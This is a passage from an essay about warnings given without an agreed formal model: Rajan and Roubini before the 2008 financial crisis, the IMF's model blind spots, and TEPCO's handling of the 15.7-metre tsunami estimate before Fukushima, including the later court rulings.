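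Rajan doubted that banks could steady the markets in a crisis. In 1998 a Russian default had frightened investors out of companies' short-term debt. The money seems to have moved into bank deposits, and the banks lent it to the companies that needed it. By 2005, however, banks themselves relied on markets to offset the risks of complicated products, so investors might distrust the banks just when everyone needed them.

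Rajan supported this with data. Between 2001 and 2004, contracts insuring against default grew from about 5% to over 30% of bank lending to private borrowers. US banks' earnings had become more volatile over twenty years, and a standard measure of how far banks were from default had stayed the same or worsened in several countries. He had statistics and some formal tools, but no model that derived the probability of a meltdown from how managers were paid.

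### The replies at Jackson Hole

Nobody seems to have rejected Rajan's warning because it lacked a formal model. Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, gave the official reply in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (Kohn, 2005). He distinguished the risk that individual investors bear from the risk to the whole system, and argued that only the first had clearly grown. He noted that output and inflation had varied much less over the previous twenty years, and that banks had kept lending between 2001 and 2003 even though share prices had collapsed and many companies had defaulted. He added that Japan, which had suffered the worst financial trouble of any industrial country, was also the one that still relied on traditional banks. Kohn also expected mutual fund companies and banks to restrain reckless managers in order to protect their reputations.

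These arguments were sensible, but two decades of calm are weak evidence about a rare disaster. Suppose the annual chance of a meltdown is 3% if Rajan is right and 1% if he is wrong. The chance of twenty quiet years is then 54% if he is right and 82% if he is wrong, a likelihood ratio of about 0.66. On these assumptions, Kohn's evidence should have lowered the odds of Rajan's view by only about a third. Rajan had made the same point in words. He had also asked whether past shocks were the right test, suggesting that a fall in share prices might do less harm than a shock to credit.

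Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called Rajan's premise "slightly Luddite" and "largely misguided". In the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's *General Discussion* (2005), he compared finance with transport. People once travelled under their own power and later came to depend on planes, trains and a few large airports. He conceded that the worst accidents became much bigger, but said the change was plainly good. His argument was qualitative and relied on analogy. Aviation became safe partly because governments regulate it closely and investigate every crash, which is nearer to what Rajan wanted than to what his critics wanted.

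The participants did not as a group insist on models. In *The Greenspan Era*, a summary of the meeting, Kahn (2005) reports that they praised Greenspan for refusing to rely on any single model and for spotting a rise in productivity before it appeared in the data. Speakers advised central bankers to use qualitative reports from businesses. They also admired Greenspan's "risk-management" approach, under which the Federal Reserve had cut interest rates in 2003 to guard against an unlikely but very damaging fall in prices. Rajan appealed to the same approach, saying that policymakers could not use uncertainty as an excuse for ever if inaction might do enough harm.

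His proposals ranged from closer supervision of hedge funds to a rule that top managers keep perhaps 10% of their pay in the funds they managed until a year after leaving. Kohn thought that managers would evade pay rules and that the rules might do unexpected harm. This was a reasonable objection to restrictions, but it didn't apply to finding out who held the risks that banks had sold, which would have imposed little burden by comparison.

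Rajan was right about the danger, but part of his explanation of how it would arise is still disputed. He expected banks to keep the riskiest slice of the mortgages they packaged, but several of the largest losses in 2008 came from slices with the highest credit ratings. In 2011 the economists Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found that banks whose chief executives had interests closely aligned with shareholders' did no better in the crisis than other banks.

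### Roubini's recession forecast

Roubini gave a more specific warning at the IMF on 7 September 2006. He put the risk of a US recession in the following year at more than 50%, according to *Seeing Crises Clearly*, a profile in the IMF's magazine (Loungani 2009). Americans had been spending money borrowed against their houses, and he thought they would soon stop. When the technology boom ended in 2001, companies had too much equipment, and interest rate cuts did not prevent a recession. Now there was a glut of houses and consumer goods, and Roubini expected rate cuts to fail again. He had spent years studying financial crises in poorer countries, and the easy lending and large foreign borrowing in the United States reminded him of them.

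He could put numbers on parts of this chain. When he returned to the IMF a year later, he noted that the amount people withdrew from their houses had fallen from $700 billion a year to less than $200 billion, according to the summary by the IMF (2007). Economists disagreed about whether people spent a quarter or a half of that money. On those figures, spending would fall by between $125 billion and $250 billion, roughly 1% to 2% of the country's output. That might be enough to cause a recession if growth was already slow, but not if it was fast, so a critic could have accepted the whole story and still asked how fast the economy would otherwise be growing.

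Stephen Mihm described the first audience's reaction in the New York Times Magazine in August 2008. The moderator joked that people might need a stiff drink, and the audience laughed. Anirvan Banerji, an economist at the Economic Cycle Research Institute, gave the formal response. According to Mihm, Banerji noted that Roubini had used no mathematical models and dismissed his forecast as the hunch of a habitual pessimist.

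The first half of this objection was at least incomplete, since Roubini later told ABC News, in *The Man Who Saw It Coming*, that he used statistical models alongside experience and history. The second half deserves more attention, because a person who predicts a recession every year supplies no information. He would give the same warning whether or not one was coming, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1. The economist Nariman Behravesh says in Entrepreneur's *The Prime of Mr. Nouriel Roubini* that "eventually something was going to be right," and claims that Roubini had told the same gloomy story for ten years.

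Roubini's earlier record gave this some support. In 2005 he and the economist Brad Setser had warned that foreign central banks might soon stop lending to the United States, causing the dollar to fall and interest rates to jump, possibly by the end of 2006. That had not happened. Banerji told Mihm that Roubini kept changing the reason for his pessimism, from trade deficits to Hurricane Katrina to oil prices, and that a forecaster who argues by analogy can choose whichever analogy suits him. But the journalist Martin Wolf, whom Loungani quotes, dated Roubini's first recession forecast to July 2006, so the forecast was new information even if the pessimism was not.

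After the crisis, admirers credited the 2006 talk with great precision, while sceptics suspected that Roubini had listed every possible disaster. *Nouriel Roubini's Secret IMF Speech* (skirchner, 2010) quotes one critic who could not obtain the speech from Roubini's firm and bet that it mentioned many dangers that never arrived. The closing passage, reproduced in The Unassuming Economist's *The Return of Dr. Doom*, supports neither side completely. It sets out a connected argument about housing, consumers and interest rates, but does not mention any bank failing. The New York Sun's *Frightening Talk of a Monster Recession* reports two further forecasts from 2006, about jobs and shares.

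| Roubini's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| A US recession by 2007 | One began in December 2007 |
| Cuts in interest rates will not prevent it | The Federal Reserve began cutting in September 2007, and the recession came anyway |
| Other countries will slow down without an outright recession | World output fell in 2009 |
| Monthly job growth will soon drop to zero | Employment kept growing until about the end of 2007 |
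| US shares will fall 15–20% by June 2007 | They rose by more than a tenth |

He did well on the main question but poorly on timing, and he was too optimistic about the rest of the world. In the summer of 2007, observers had reason to think Banerji had won the argument.

Banerji's institute had a good record too. It built leading indexes from statistics that had usually turned down before past recessions, and The Economist wrote in 2005 that it might be the only organisation to have given advance warning of the last three recessions, without a false alarm. It was reasonable in 2006 to prefer those indexes to Roubini's analogies. But such an index relies on the next recession resembling earlier ones, and the institute did not publicly declare a recession until March 2008, three months after it had started. In September 2011 it predicted another recession, which never came. It also kept parts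 of its method secret, so outsiders could not check its assumptions as they could those of a published model.

Another critique, Institutional Economics' *The Dr Strangelove of Global Macro, Part II*, had argued that nobody can reliably forecast a recession, because policymakers would see the same evidence and act to prevent it. This holds when policymakers recognise a danger and can stop it. Roubini had explained why he thought they could not stop this one, so a reply had to address that claim.

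The IMF invited Roubini back in September 2007, when credit markets had begun to seize up. Charles Collyns, an IMF official, joked that Roubini had perhaps not been pessimistic enough. That was true even of the new talk, in which Roubini discussed losses of $50 billion to $150 billion on subprime mortgages, the riskiest kind, and did not expect a global recession. By April 2008 the IMF estimated total losses in the financial system at nearly $1 trillion.

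### The crisis that many economists expected

Many leading economists in these years worried instead about the dollar. The United States was buying far more from abroad than it sold, and foreigners, including central banks, covered the difference by lending to it. As Kahn describes it, economists feared that foreigners would stop lending. The dollar would then fall, imports would cost more, the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates to control inflation, and the economy would slow. Summers, who had been dismissive of Rajan, says in GlobalCapital's *The coming of the storm* that nobody could be confident of avoiding a "disorderly adjustment".

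This warning had formal models behind it. Maurice Obstfeld and Kenneth Rogoff calculated in 2005 that closing the deficit could require the dollar to lose more than 30% of its value, and Krugman published a model in 2007 in which investors suddenly realize they have been too optimistic about the currency. But MoneyWeek's *The Global Economy Is Set for a Hard Landing* acknowledges that audiences always asked when the adjustment would come, and that critics could point to years of false alarms.

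When the crisis came in 2008, the opposite happened. Frightened investors bought American government debt, the dollar rose, and the Federal Reserve cut interest rates almost to zero. In *Crashed* (2018), the historian Adam Tooze argues that economists had prepared for the wrong crisis because they thought in terms of trade between national economies, when the danger lay in the balance sheets of large banks.

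This kind of risk could be missing from the trade figures. If a German bank borrows $100 billion in New York and uses it to buy American mortgage securities, the money leaving the United States equals the money coming back, so the net flow is zero. Yet the bank has to keep renewing $100 billion of dollar loans against assets that may lose their value. European banks had done this on a huge scale. At the end of 2008 the Federal Reserve was lending more than $500 billion to other central banks, largely so that foreign banks could get dollars.

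The accepted models had misdirected attention to a danger that did not materialise. In 2011 the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, which is part of the IMF but works separately from its staff, found that a 2007 decision had turned staff towards exchange rates and reinforced their concern with trade imbalances. The imbalances were relevant, since foreign lending probably helped to keep American interest rates low and house prices high. But the economists who modelled them expected the trouble to start in the currency market.

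### What the IMF's models left out

In April 2007, seven months after Roubini's first talk, the IMF said in its main forecast that the risks to the world economy were less threatening than six months earlier. The 2011 evaluation attributed this partly to the fact that many IMF economists treated models as "the only valid tool" for analysing circumstances too complex to model. It also criticised the models themselves, especially dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models, which economists had come to use for most policy discussions.

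In such a model, households and firms plan ahead, random shocks disturb their plans, and the economy gradually returns to normal. The simplest textbook version has three equations. One of them describes spending:

x = xᵉ − (i − πᵉ − r)/σ.

Here x is the gap between actual and normal output, xᵉ is the gap people expect next period, i is the interest rate and πᵉ is expected inflation. r is the interest rate, after inflation, at which output would stay normal, and σ measures how unwilling people are to move their spending from one year to another. The other two equations describe inflation and the central bank's choice of interest rate. The model has no banks, so it cannot represent a bank failure. Since all households are alike, no household owes money to another. An economist could not use these equations to study what happens when homeowners have borrowed too much, whatever numbers were put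 in.

The IMF's models were larger, but according to the evaluation they included money and asset markets only in "the most rudimentary manner". Economists knew how to do better. In 1999 Ben Bernanke, who ran the Federal Reserve during the crisis, had published a model with two colleagues in which falling asset values make borrowing more expensive and deepen a slump. Their approach had not become standard.

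According to the evaluation, staff should have made more use of balance-sheet analysis, which lists what each household, company or bank owns and owes. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets, bought with $96 of borrowed money and $4 of its own, and its lenders won't let its assets exceed 25 times its own money. If the assets lose 1% of their value, the bank has $99 of assets and $3 of its own money. It can then hold only $75 of assets, so a $1 loss forces it to sell $24 worth. Those sales lower prices and put other banks in the same position. The IMF ran stress tests on banks, but the evaluation found that these usually omitted such second-round effects, and some officials believed that the tests had encouraged complacency.

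Balance sheets can also mislead when asset prices are inflated. A family that owes $270,000 on a house priced at $400,000 looks safe, but if the price reflects a bubble and falls to $250,000, the family owes more than the house is worth. The evaluation found that IMF staff had sometimes made the mistake of taking such prices at face value. Better models using the same house prices would not have corrected it.

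### Careers, deference and missing data

The evaluators blamed both models and groupthink among economists who believed that financial markets could largely regulate themselves and that crises were unlikely in rich countries. Some senior staff said that strongly contrarian views could "ruin one's career". Others felt unable to challenge the United States or Britain, which had expert central banks, privileged access to data and a large share of the votes at the IMF. Departments did not share information, so a warning in the IMF's report on financial stability might never reach the team writing about the country concerned. The evaluators admitted that they had ranked these causes by judgement.

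The IMF's behaviour towards poorer countries suggests that deference to large members, more than a demand for models, held back its warnings about rich countries. Its economists had raised alarms about poorer countries with less data than they had for rich ones, and they felt freer to criticise small members than large ones. If a demand for models had been the main obstacle, it should have suppressed those warnings as well. The comparison is imperfect because economists had long had accepted models of currency crises in poorer countries, but no equally familiar model of a banking collapse in a rich one.

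IMF staff disputed parts of the diagnosis in a response printed with the Independent Evaluation Office's report. They called groupthink "as much a description as an explanation". They thought the evaluators should have examined how staff had weighed contrarian views against the much larger body of opposing evidence, which staff admitted they had misjudged. They also pointed out that most financial experts had missed the crisis, and that those who had foreseen it were mainly conventional economists with doctorates from American and British universities. Hiring a more varied staff might therefore not have helped.

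The two sides also disagreed about data. Staff said they had lacked information about hidden exposures and the links between banks, partly because national supervisors would not share it. The evaluators replied that country teams usually received what they asked for, and had ignored published figures on debt and risky lending. Both claims could be true, because an economist whose model has no banks has little reason to request figures on individual banks and may never discover how much supervisors are withholding.

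The best staff objection to the recommendation that the IMF lean towards stressing risks was that the extra warnings would include more false alarms, and governments might stop listening. Officials could also end up repeating a standard list of dangers in every report. The IMF could have investigated without announcing anything, which carried less risk of losing governments' attention. Its notice for Roubini's second talk, *The Risk of a U.S. Hard Landing* (IMF, 2007), describes staff as listening carefully even to contrarian opinions, but the evaluators found that IMF reports rarely referred to outside analysts who had pointed to the growing risks in financial markets.

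### Bezemer's twelve forecasters

In *No One Saw This Coming*, the economist Dirk Bezemer (2009) looked for people who had forecast the crisis correctly. To qualify, a forecaster had to have explained how he reached his conclusion, linked the fall in house prices to a recession, made the forecast publicly himself, and attached some timing to it. Twelve people qualified: Dean Baker, Wynne Godley, Fred Harrison, Michael Hudson, Eric Janszen, Steve Keen, Jakob Madsen, Jens Sørensen, Kurt Richebächer, Peter Schiff, Robert Shiller and Roubini. Rajan had attached no date to his warning, and is not on the list.

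Bezemer concluded that accounting models, which track flows of money and the debts they leave behind, had helped people to anticipate the crisis, while the equilibrium models of mainstream economics had not. Godley, a former British Treasury economist, had developed the clearest example. It starts from an identity, a statement that is true by definition:

private saving minus investment = government deficit − current-account deficit.

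The current-account deficit is roughly how much more a country spends abroad than it earns there. In 2006 it was about 6% of US output, and the government's deficit was about 2%. The private sector's balance was therefore 2 − 6 = −4%, so American households and firms together were spending more than their income and covering the gap by borrowing or selling assets.

The identity yields a forecast only when combined with a claim about behaviour, that people cannot increase their debts faster than their incomes for ever. Suppose households earn $100 and spend $110 by borrowing $10. If lenders refuse to lend more, even without demanding repayment, households can spend only $100. Spending falls by 9%, other people's incomes fall with it, and some of those people can no longer pay their debts.

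Godley had a formal model, with written assumptions that others could check, but few of the economists who advised central banks used it. His case suggests that the obstacle was the profession's preference for one kind of model. A rule requiring the standard model would have excluded him, even though he met the broader requirement of having a model.

The list makes the evidence for the wider claim look stronger than it is. Only some of the twelve, notably Godley and Keen, used equations. Others reasoned about debt and asset prices in words. The list includes Roubini, whom Banerji had criticised for using no models. Bezemer also grouped the twelve together after the crisis.

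Bezemer also chose his forecasters because they had been right, which raises the problem that people remember successful warnings better than failed ones. Twelve successes would be impressive if twenty people had used accounting methods, but much less so if two thousand had. Among ten thousand forecasters who each had one chance in 800 of making such a forecast by luck, about twelve would succeed. Luck alone would not lead all twelve to emphasise debt, but pessimists about the economy often do, so we would expect to find that emphasis among the lucky ones too.

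A fairer test would include how the same people and methods performed elsewhere. Keen also expected Australian house prices to fall by as much as 40%. They rose instead, though this may have been because the government increased its grants to first-time buyers. Schiff predicted very high inflation after the crisis, and it did not come. Godley was right that American private borrowing was unsustainable, but he had been warning about it since 1999, years before the crisis. Accounting models may still be useful, but these cases show that Bezemer's survey cannot be used to estimate how often warnings based on them are right. A central bank would need to know that before raising interest rates in response to one.

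### Which questions economists choose to model

The effect of requiring a model depends on what researchers have chosen to model. George Akerlof, who shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics, argues in *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics* (2020) that his profession rewards "hard" work, meaning work with precise methods, over "soft" work, even when the softer question matters more. Journals and universities apply this standard to publication and promotion, so economists learn to avoid important subjects that are difficult to study precisely.

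In 2005, an ambitious young economist would have found it much easier to publish a precise measurement of how a tax change affected mortgages in one state than a study of whether the whole system of mortgages, securities and short-term bank loans was safe. The broader study would have meant combining incomplete data, interviews and knowledge of several specialties. Rajan made a similar complaint when he praised Roubini for speaking out. He told Loungani that most academics fear to discuss things where "everything is not neatly nailed in a model".

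Akerlof argues more from experience than from measurement, and precise work is easier for others to check. But what happened after the crisis supports him on one point. Economists already knew how to model credit, unlike Rosenstein-Rodan's economies of scale, and after 2008 they quickly produced many models with banks and indebted households. An official who waited in 2006 for a standard model of the coming crisis would have been waiting for work that was possible but that few economists had much reason to do.

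## Fukushima: a tsunami warning that waited for an agreed earthquake model

Unlike the IMF's economists, the managers of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, on Japan's north-east coast, had a formal model that included the danger they faced. By 2008 a subsidiary of the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres there. The ground around reactors 1 to 4 stood at 10 metres. TEPCO asked outside engineers to study whether the earthquake assumed in the calculation was realistic, and they had not finished when a magnitude 9 earthquake struck on 11 March 2011. A wave about 14 metres high flooded the buildings and knocked out the power that kept the reactors cool, and three reactors melted down. The tsunami killed about 19,000 people along the whole coast.

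### How engineers calculate a tsunami

Most large tsunamis begin when one plate of the earth's crust slips under another and the seabed above suddenly moves. A wave-source model describes that slip. In its simplest form it is a tilted rectangle on the boundary between the plates, with a position, depth, length, width and slip, which is how far one side moves past the other. A computer uses these to calculate how much the seabed rises or falls, shifts the water above it by the same amount, and simulates the wave as it travels to the coast. The wave's speed is √(gh), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the depth of the water, so it travels at about 200 metres a second where the sea is 4,000 metres deep, but only 10 metres a second where it is 10 metres deep. As the front slows down near the shore, the water behind catches up and the wave grows taller.

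The rectangle also determines the size of the earthquake. The seismic moment is M₀ = μLWD, where μ is the stiffness of the rock, L and W are the rectangle's length and width, and D is the slip. The magnitude is (log₁₀M₀ − 9.1)/1.5. If μ is 40 billion pascals, a fault 200 km long and 100 km wide that slips 7 metres produces an earthquake of magnitude 8.4.

The argument in Japan was mostly about where to put the rectangles that represent faults in a tsunami model, and how much slip to give them. A model with no rectangle off Fukushima cannot produce a large wave from there. In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a manual for nuclear plants. It included no tsunami source off Fukushima near the Japan Trench, where the plates meet. TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources*, a chronology of its decisions, explains that in this area "no tsunami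 had happened before and therefore there was no wave sources model". TEPCO followed the manual and prepared for a wave of 5.7 metres. The plant's original design had allowed for 3.1 metres, the height of a tsunami that crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960.

### The 2002 assessment

Five months after the manual appeared, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government body, reached a different view. It concluded that a "tsunami earthquake" of about magnitude 8, which shakes the land weakly but raises a large wave, could happen anywhere along the trench from Sanriku in the north to Boso, near Tokyo. A Tokyo High Court judgment of June 2025 describes the reasoning. Records showed three such earthquakes in 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896, none of them off Fukushima. But the plate boundary has much the same shape along the whole trench, so the seismologists thought that since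 such earthquakes had happened at both ends, they could also happen in between.

The argument rested on mechanism and analogy, with a short calculation. If such earthquakes strike at random, at an average rate of three every 400 years, the chance of at least one in the next 30 years is 1 − e^(−30 × 3/400), or 20%. For a single stretch of about 200 km, such as the one off Fukushima, the assessment gave a chance of about 6%.

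The seismologists were unsure where the 1611 earthquake had started, and in the High Court's view they kept it on the list partly because dropping it would have weakened the warning. Counting only two earthquakes would have lowered the 30-year probability from 20% to 14%. Disaster officials at the Cabinet Office would have preferred not to publish the assessment, because they doubted that a similar shape, without geological surveys, could justify large investments. They got a sentence about the scarcity of data into the preface. In 2003 the Headquarters graded the reliability of its own assessments from A to D, and gave this one an A for the size of the earthquake but a C for its location and its probability. The C for probability meant that the 20% figure was uncertain and could have been too low as easily as too high.

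In August 2002 the nuclear regulator asked TEPCO to calculate the tsunami that such an earthquake would cause at Fukushima. A TEPCO engineer resisted for about 40 minutes. The regulator then let him ask one of the seismologists how the Headquarters had reached its view. When TEPCO later proposed to deal with the assessment in the Society's research on tsunami probabilities, the regulator did not object. TEPCO did not commission the calculation until January 2008, and it had the main result by March.

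### The 15.7-metre estimate

TEPCO ordered the calculation because the regulator had told power companies to recheck their plants against new earthquake guidelines. Its civil engineers decided they could not leave out the 2002 assessment, mainly because a seismologist who would review their work supported it. The subsidiary took the source model for the 1896 earthquake, moved it south to the trench off Fukushima, and chose the conditions that produced the largest wave at the plant. The calculated wave reached 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site, where it would leave 5.7 metres of water on the ground. Directly in front of reactors 1 to 4, it reached only 9.3 metres.

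On 10 June 2008 the engineers presented these figures to Sakae Muto, deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division. The estimated tsunami height surprised everyone. To keep the water out, TEPCO would need a wall about 10 metres high on ground that was already 10 metres high, or a lower wall with a breakwater out at sea. When Muto asked about the basis for the assessment, an engineer conceded that the Headquarters had given no clear grounds, but said that it could not be ruled out scientifically.

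At the end of July Muto decided to stop planning the defences and ask the Society of Civil Engineers to examine the assumptions. In a paper for other power companies, TEPCO allowed about three years for this. It acknowledged that no seismological data could refute the assessment, and that it would find the assessment hard to reject completely even after the study. It also proposed taking whatever protective measures were possible in the meantime. At Japan Atomic Power, which ran a plant further south, somebody asked whether it was all right to put things off like this, but the company agreed to the plan. When the tsunami came, TEPCO had still done nothing at Fukushima Daiichi to prepare for water above 10 metres.

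Okuyama (2024), in *Staff Perceptions of Tsunami Risk on the Fukushima Coast*, used court records to compare what TEPCO employees and executives thought in 2008 and 2009, and found that concern about the tsunami fell as rank rose. But according to the High Court, even the engineers who wanted defences did not think such a wave was imminent.

### Sand from the year 869

Geologists were meanwhile collecting evidence that did not depend on the 2002 assessment. An imperial court chronicle describes a great earthquake and flood in north-east Japan in 869, during the Jogan era. Okamura (2012), in *Reconstruction of the 869 Jogan tsunami*, explains how his team at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology looked for traces of it beneath rice fields. They found sand that the sea had left at least 4 km inland on the Sendai plain, north of Fukushima. They also found older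 layers, and radiocarbon dating of plant remains suggested that tsunamis of this kind came roughly every 500 years.

The sand proved that a huge tsunami had come, but the team still had to work out what earthquake could have caused it. They simulated tsunamis from faults of different sizes and depths and compared the flooded area with the area of the sand. They settled on the magnitude 8.4 earthquake described above, with 7 metres of slip. This was a minimum, because they did not know how far the fault extended to the north and south, and they assumed that the water had stopped where the sand stopped. In 2011 the sea went 1 to 2 km further inland than the sand it left behind.

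TEPCO received a draft of the Jogan model in 2008 and used it to calculate a wave of less than 10 metres at the plant. But the company had not varied the details of the fault to allow for uncertainty. The High Court accepted that doing so would probably have raised the result by 20% to 30%, which would turn a 9-metre wave, for example, into one of 11 or 12 metres.

In June 2009 Yukinobu Okamura, the team's leader, told a regulatory panel that it was unacceptable to leave the Jogan tsunami out of its discussion. "I would like to ask why you have not touched on this at all," he said (Kageyama 2012, *Japan planned review of tsunami risk, but too late*). The next month the regulator published its evaluation of TEPCO's interim safety report and told the company to respond appropriately to the results of the Jogan research. TEPCO referred the Jogan model to the Society as well, and began its own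 search for tsunami sand. It found none from 869 in the south of Fukushima Prefecture. This was only weak evidence against a large wave there, because farming and natural conditions can destroy such layers.

By March 2011 the position was as follows.

| Claim | Support | Still in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| A huge tsunami struck the region in 869 | Geological evidence and a chronicle | How far south it was large |
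| An earthquake of at least magnitude 8.4 caused it | Calculation fitted to the sand | The full size and extent of the fault |
| A tsunami earthquake could happen off Fukushima | Historical earthquakes elsewhere on the trench and the shape of the plate boundary | Whether the trench off Fukushima behaves like the trench off Sanriku |
| Such an earthquake could send a 15.7-metre wave to the plant | Calculation using the 1896 source model | Whether the fault could slip as much there as it had off Sanriku |

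Researchers did disagree about where along the trench tsunami earthquakes could happen. Some thought these earthquakes might need soft sediment, which is plentiful off Sanriku but not further south. When the Society surveyed six seismologists in 2004, they gave an average weight of 60% to the view that tsunami earthquakes could happen anywhere along the trench, and 40% to the view that they could happen only where they had happened before. A survey of eight in 2008 split the first view in two. The average weights were 39% for equally large slips everywhere, 29% for smaller slips in the south, and 32% for no such earthquakes outside the known places. Overall, the experts thought a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima was more likely to be possible than not, although many doubted that it would be as large as the one in the calculation.

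Okamura's team had given its results to the Headquarters in spring 2010, and the Headquarters was due to announce its evaluation in April 2011. On 2 March 2011 the Society's committee decided to keep gathering information about Jogan because the source model might still change. Five days later TEPCO showed the regulator a three-page summary of the higher estimates and promised a new assessment of the plant by October. Masaru Kobayashi, the regulator's head of earthquake safety, says he asked for a quick response, but the government ordered no immediate action. A TEPCO spokeswoman later told Kageyama, "None of the findings were conclusive." TEPCO's summary had claimed that research by Yuichi Namegaya, one of Okamura's colleagues, showed that reassessing the risk would take two or three more years. Namegaya replied that it was already clear the danger existed, although its extent needed more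 study.

### How the courts judged the assessment

Japanese courts have considered whether TEPCO's executives were criminally negligent, whether the state should have forced the company to act, and whether the executives owed the company damages. The courts have disagreed about how much anyone should have relied on the 2002 assessment.

Three executives, including Muto, faced criminal charges over the deaths of 44 hospital patients during the evacuation. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019 because it doubted that the assessment was objectively reliable, according to *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?*, an article by the anti-nuclear organisation CNIC. Reuters' *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex-Tepco execs over Fukushima disaster* (2023) reports that an appeal failed in January 2023. The Supreme Court confirmed the acquittals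 of Muto and Ichiro Takekuro in March 2025, after the third defendant had died. It held that a tsunami of that size was unforeseeable, according to an Associated Press report carried by MarketBeat.

On 17 June 2022, the Supreme Court ruled on the evacuees' case against the state. According to a summary by JAIF, a nuclear industry association, the majority described the calculation as reasonable and sufficiently cautious by the standards of the time. The evacuees lost because the majority thought a sea wall built to that calculation would probably not have stopped the actual wave. One of the four judges dissented.

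A month later, in a shareholder lawsuit, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen. The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* reports that the court found "considerable scientific reliability" in the assessment because the country's leading researchers had compiled it. The judges called Muto's referral to the Society a "failure to take action". They also thought TEPCO could have made the main buildings watertight in about two years, which would have been in time.

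The Tokyo High Court reversed this award on 6 June 2025. It agreed that TEPCO should have respected the assessment, but reasoned that directors who had really foreseen a wave above 10 metres would have had to shut down the plant, because sea defences would take years to build and nobody could show that the wave would not come first. In practice, they would have had to shut down the nearby Fukushima Daini plant too. The two plants generated about 23% of the electricity used in TEPCO's area, and fuel for the replacement power would have cost more than ten times as much per unit. The court therefore required evidence strong enough to justify a shutdown even to people who cared most about the electricity supply. It found the assessment too weak for this, because it had C grades and a cautionary preface, and experts were divided over it. The court also gave weight to the fact that the regulator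 had accepted TEPCO's handling of the assessment in 2002, and that neither the other nuclear companies nor the scientists whom TEPCO consulted in 2008 had objected to Muto's referral.

The court had a point, because it would be odd for a director who believed a catastrophic wave might come any day to keep the reactors running for years while workers built a wall. But the court in effect required the same evidence for preparing for a danger as for restricting the dangerous activity. A company that is unsure whether a wave is possible can sensibly buy a generator without shutting down reactors that supply a fifth of the region's electricity.

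The judges were also deciding whether individuals should pay an enormous sum, which is a separate question from whether TEPCO acted wisely. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* notes that a parliamentary commission considered the wider question in 2012 and called the accident a "manmade disaster". The High Court itself said that, after the accident, directors should face a stricter duty based on less specific evidence.

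The shareholders' lawyer, Hiroyuki Kawai, objected that the ruling would let everyone escape liability, because nobody can predict earthquakes and tsunamis today either. Nuclear Engineering International reported that he intended to appeal to the Supreme Court. *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*, a review that nippon.com published in March 2026, mentions no later ruling in the case, but reports that in January 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed appeals in nine lawsuits by evacuees, leaving the rulings in the state's favour in place. An Osaka court relied on the 2022 decision again in September, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026).

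### Sea walls, watertight doors and generators

TEPCO's defenders are right that the calculation did not predict the 2011 disaster. The Supreme Court compared the model's magnitude 8.2 earthquake with the real one of magnitude 9.1, which released about 22 times as much energy. The fault slipped more than 50 metres in places. The model also predicted the highest water at the northern and southern ends of the site, so engineers might have built high walls there and left the front of the reactors exposed. The High Court saw no realistic prospect that TEPCO could have finished the works by March 2011, even if Muto had ordered them as soon as he saw the estimate.

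These arguments are much weaker against smaller measures. According to the Taipei Times (2025), the shareholders argued that TEPCO could have put an emergency power source on higher ground. A generator on a hill above the plant, with cables and switchgear that also stay dry, gives the same protection whether the wave is 11 or 15 metres high. TEPCO could have justified one without knowing which fault would slip, or by how much, as long as it had some reason to think that water might rise above 10 metres. The High Court found that about a metre of water above the ground could have cut off all the main power supplies.

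Watertight doors require a little more information, because an engineer has to know what pressure they must withstand. Still water 1 metre deep presses on the bottom of a door with about 10 kilopascals, and water 5.7 metres deep presses with about 56 kilopascals. Moving water and debris add to this. The 15.7-metre estimate would have been good enough for a first design.

The High Court replied that engineers before 2011 aimed to keep water off the site and used watertight doors only as a supplement. It therefore did not believe that anyone would have relied on doors alone against 5 metres of water. But Japan Atomic Power began work at its Tokai No. 2 plant before the Society had finished. It built an embankment against a smaller tsunami and added waterproof doors and shutters to the buildings, because the wave calculated from the 1896 source model would still flood the site. It finished in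 September 2009. The High Court considered the doors inadequate, and the 2011 wave at Tokai was too low to test them, but the work shows that a company could prepare for an earthquake without having accepted the assumptions used to model it.

TEPCO's own figures also supported spending some money on protection. In 2004 its subsidiary put the chance of a wave above 10 metres at slightly less than one in 100,000 a year, or about 0.03% over 30 years. The District Court put the cost of the accident at 13.3 trillion yen, and 0.03% of that is 4 billion yen. A measure that would reliably have prevented the accident was therefore worth up to about 4 billion yen, enough for generators and batteries but not for a breakwater. A revised study, which reached TEPCO just after the accident, put the chance close to one in 10,000 a year, which raises the figure to about 40 billion yen. The High Court stressed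 that the method was still experimental, but doubts about it did not justify treating the chance as zero.

Muto had respectable reasons for asking for more study. The estimate was startling, the assessment was six years old, and the experts TEPCO consulted did not object. But the request became a delay, because TEPCO left the plant unprotected in the meantime and no committee could be expected to settle the question in three years. Seismologists cannot run experiments on a plate boundary, and these earthquakes happen centuries apart. TEPCO also did not say in advance what finding would lead it to build defences. When the Jogan research arrived, TEPCO sent it to the same committee.

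Okamura, whose own work had not yet been officially evaluated, defends his team's caution. He thinks that people would have ignored a prediction of a giant tsunami without clear evidence, and he proposes that an official body publish quick, provisional evaluations. He is also uneasy that the government began to plan for the largest possible earthquake after the disaster. Geologists cannot yet say how large that is, so he warns that officials may now prepare for larger earthquakes and tsunamis than necessary.

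## Ice sheets and the ozone hole: dangers missing from the models

Glaciologists, like Japan's seismologists, have had to warn of an event too rare for anyone to have measured. In January 1978 John Mercer of Ohio State University argued in Nature that burning fossil fuels could destroy most of the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by about 5 metres. He took his warming figures from a computer model, but no model could show how the ice would respond, so he argued that part in words.

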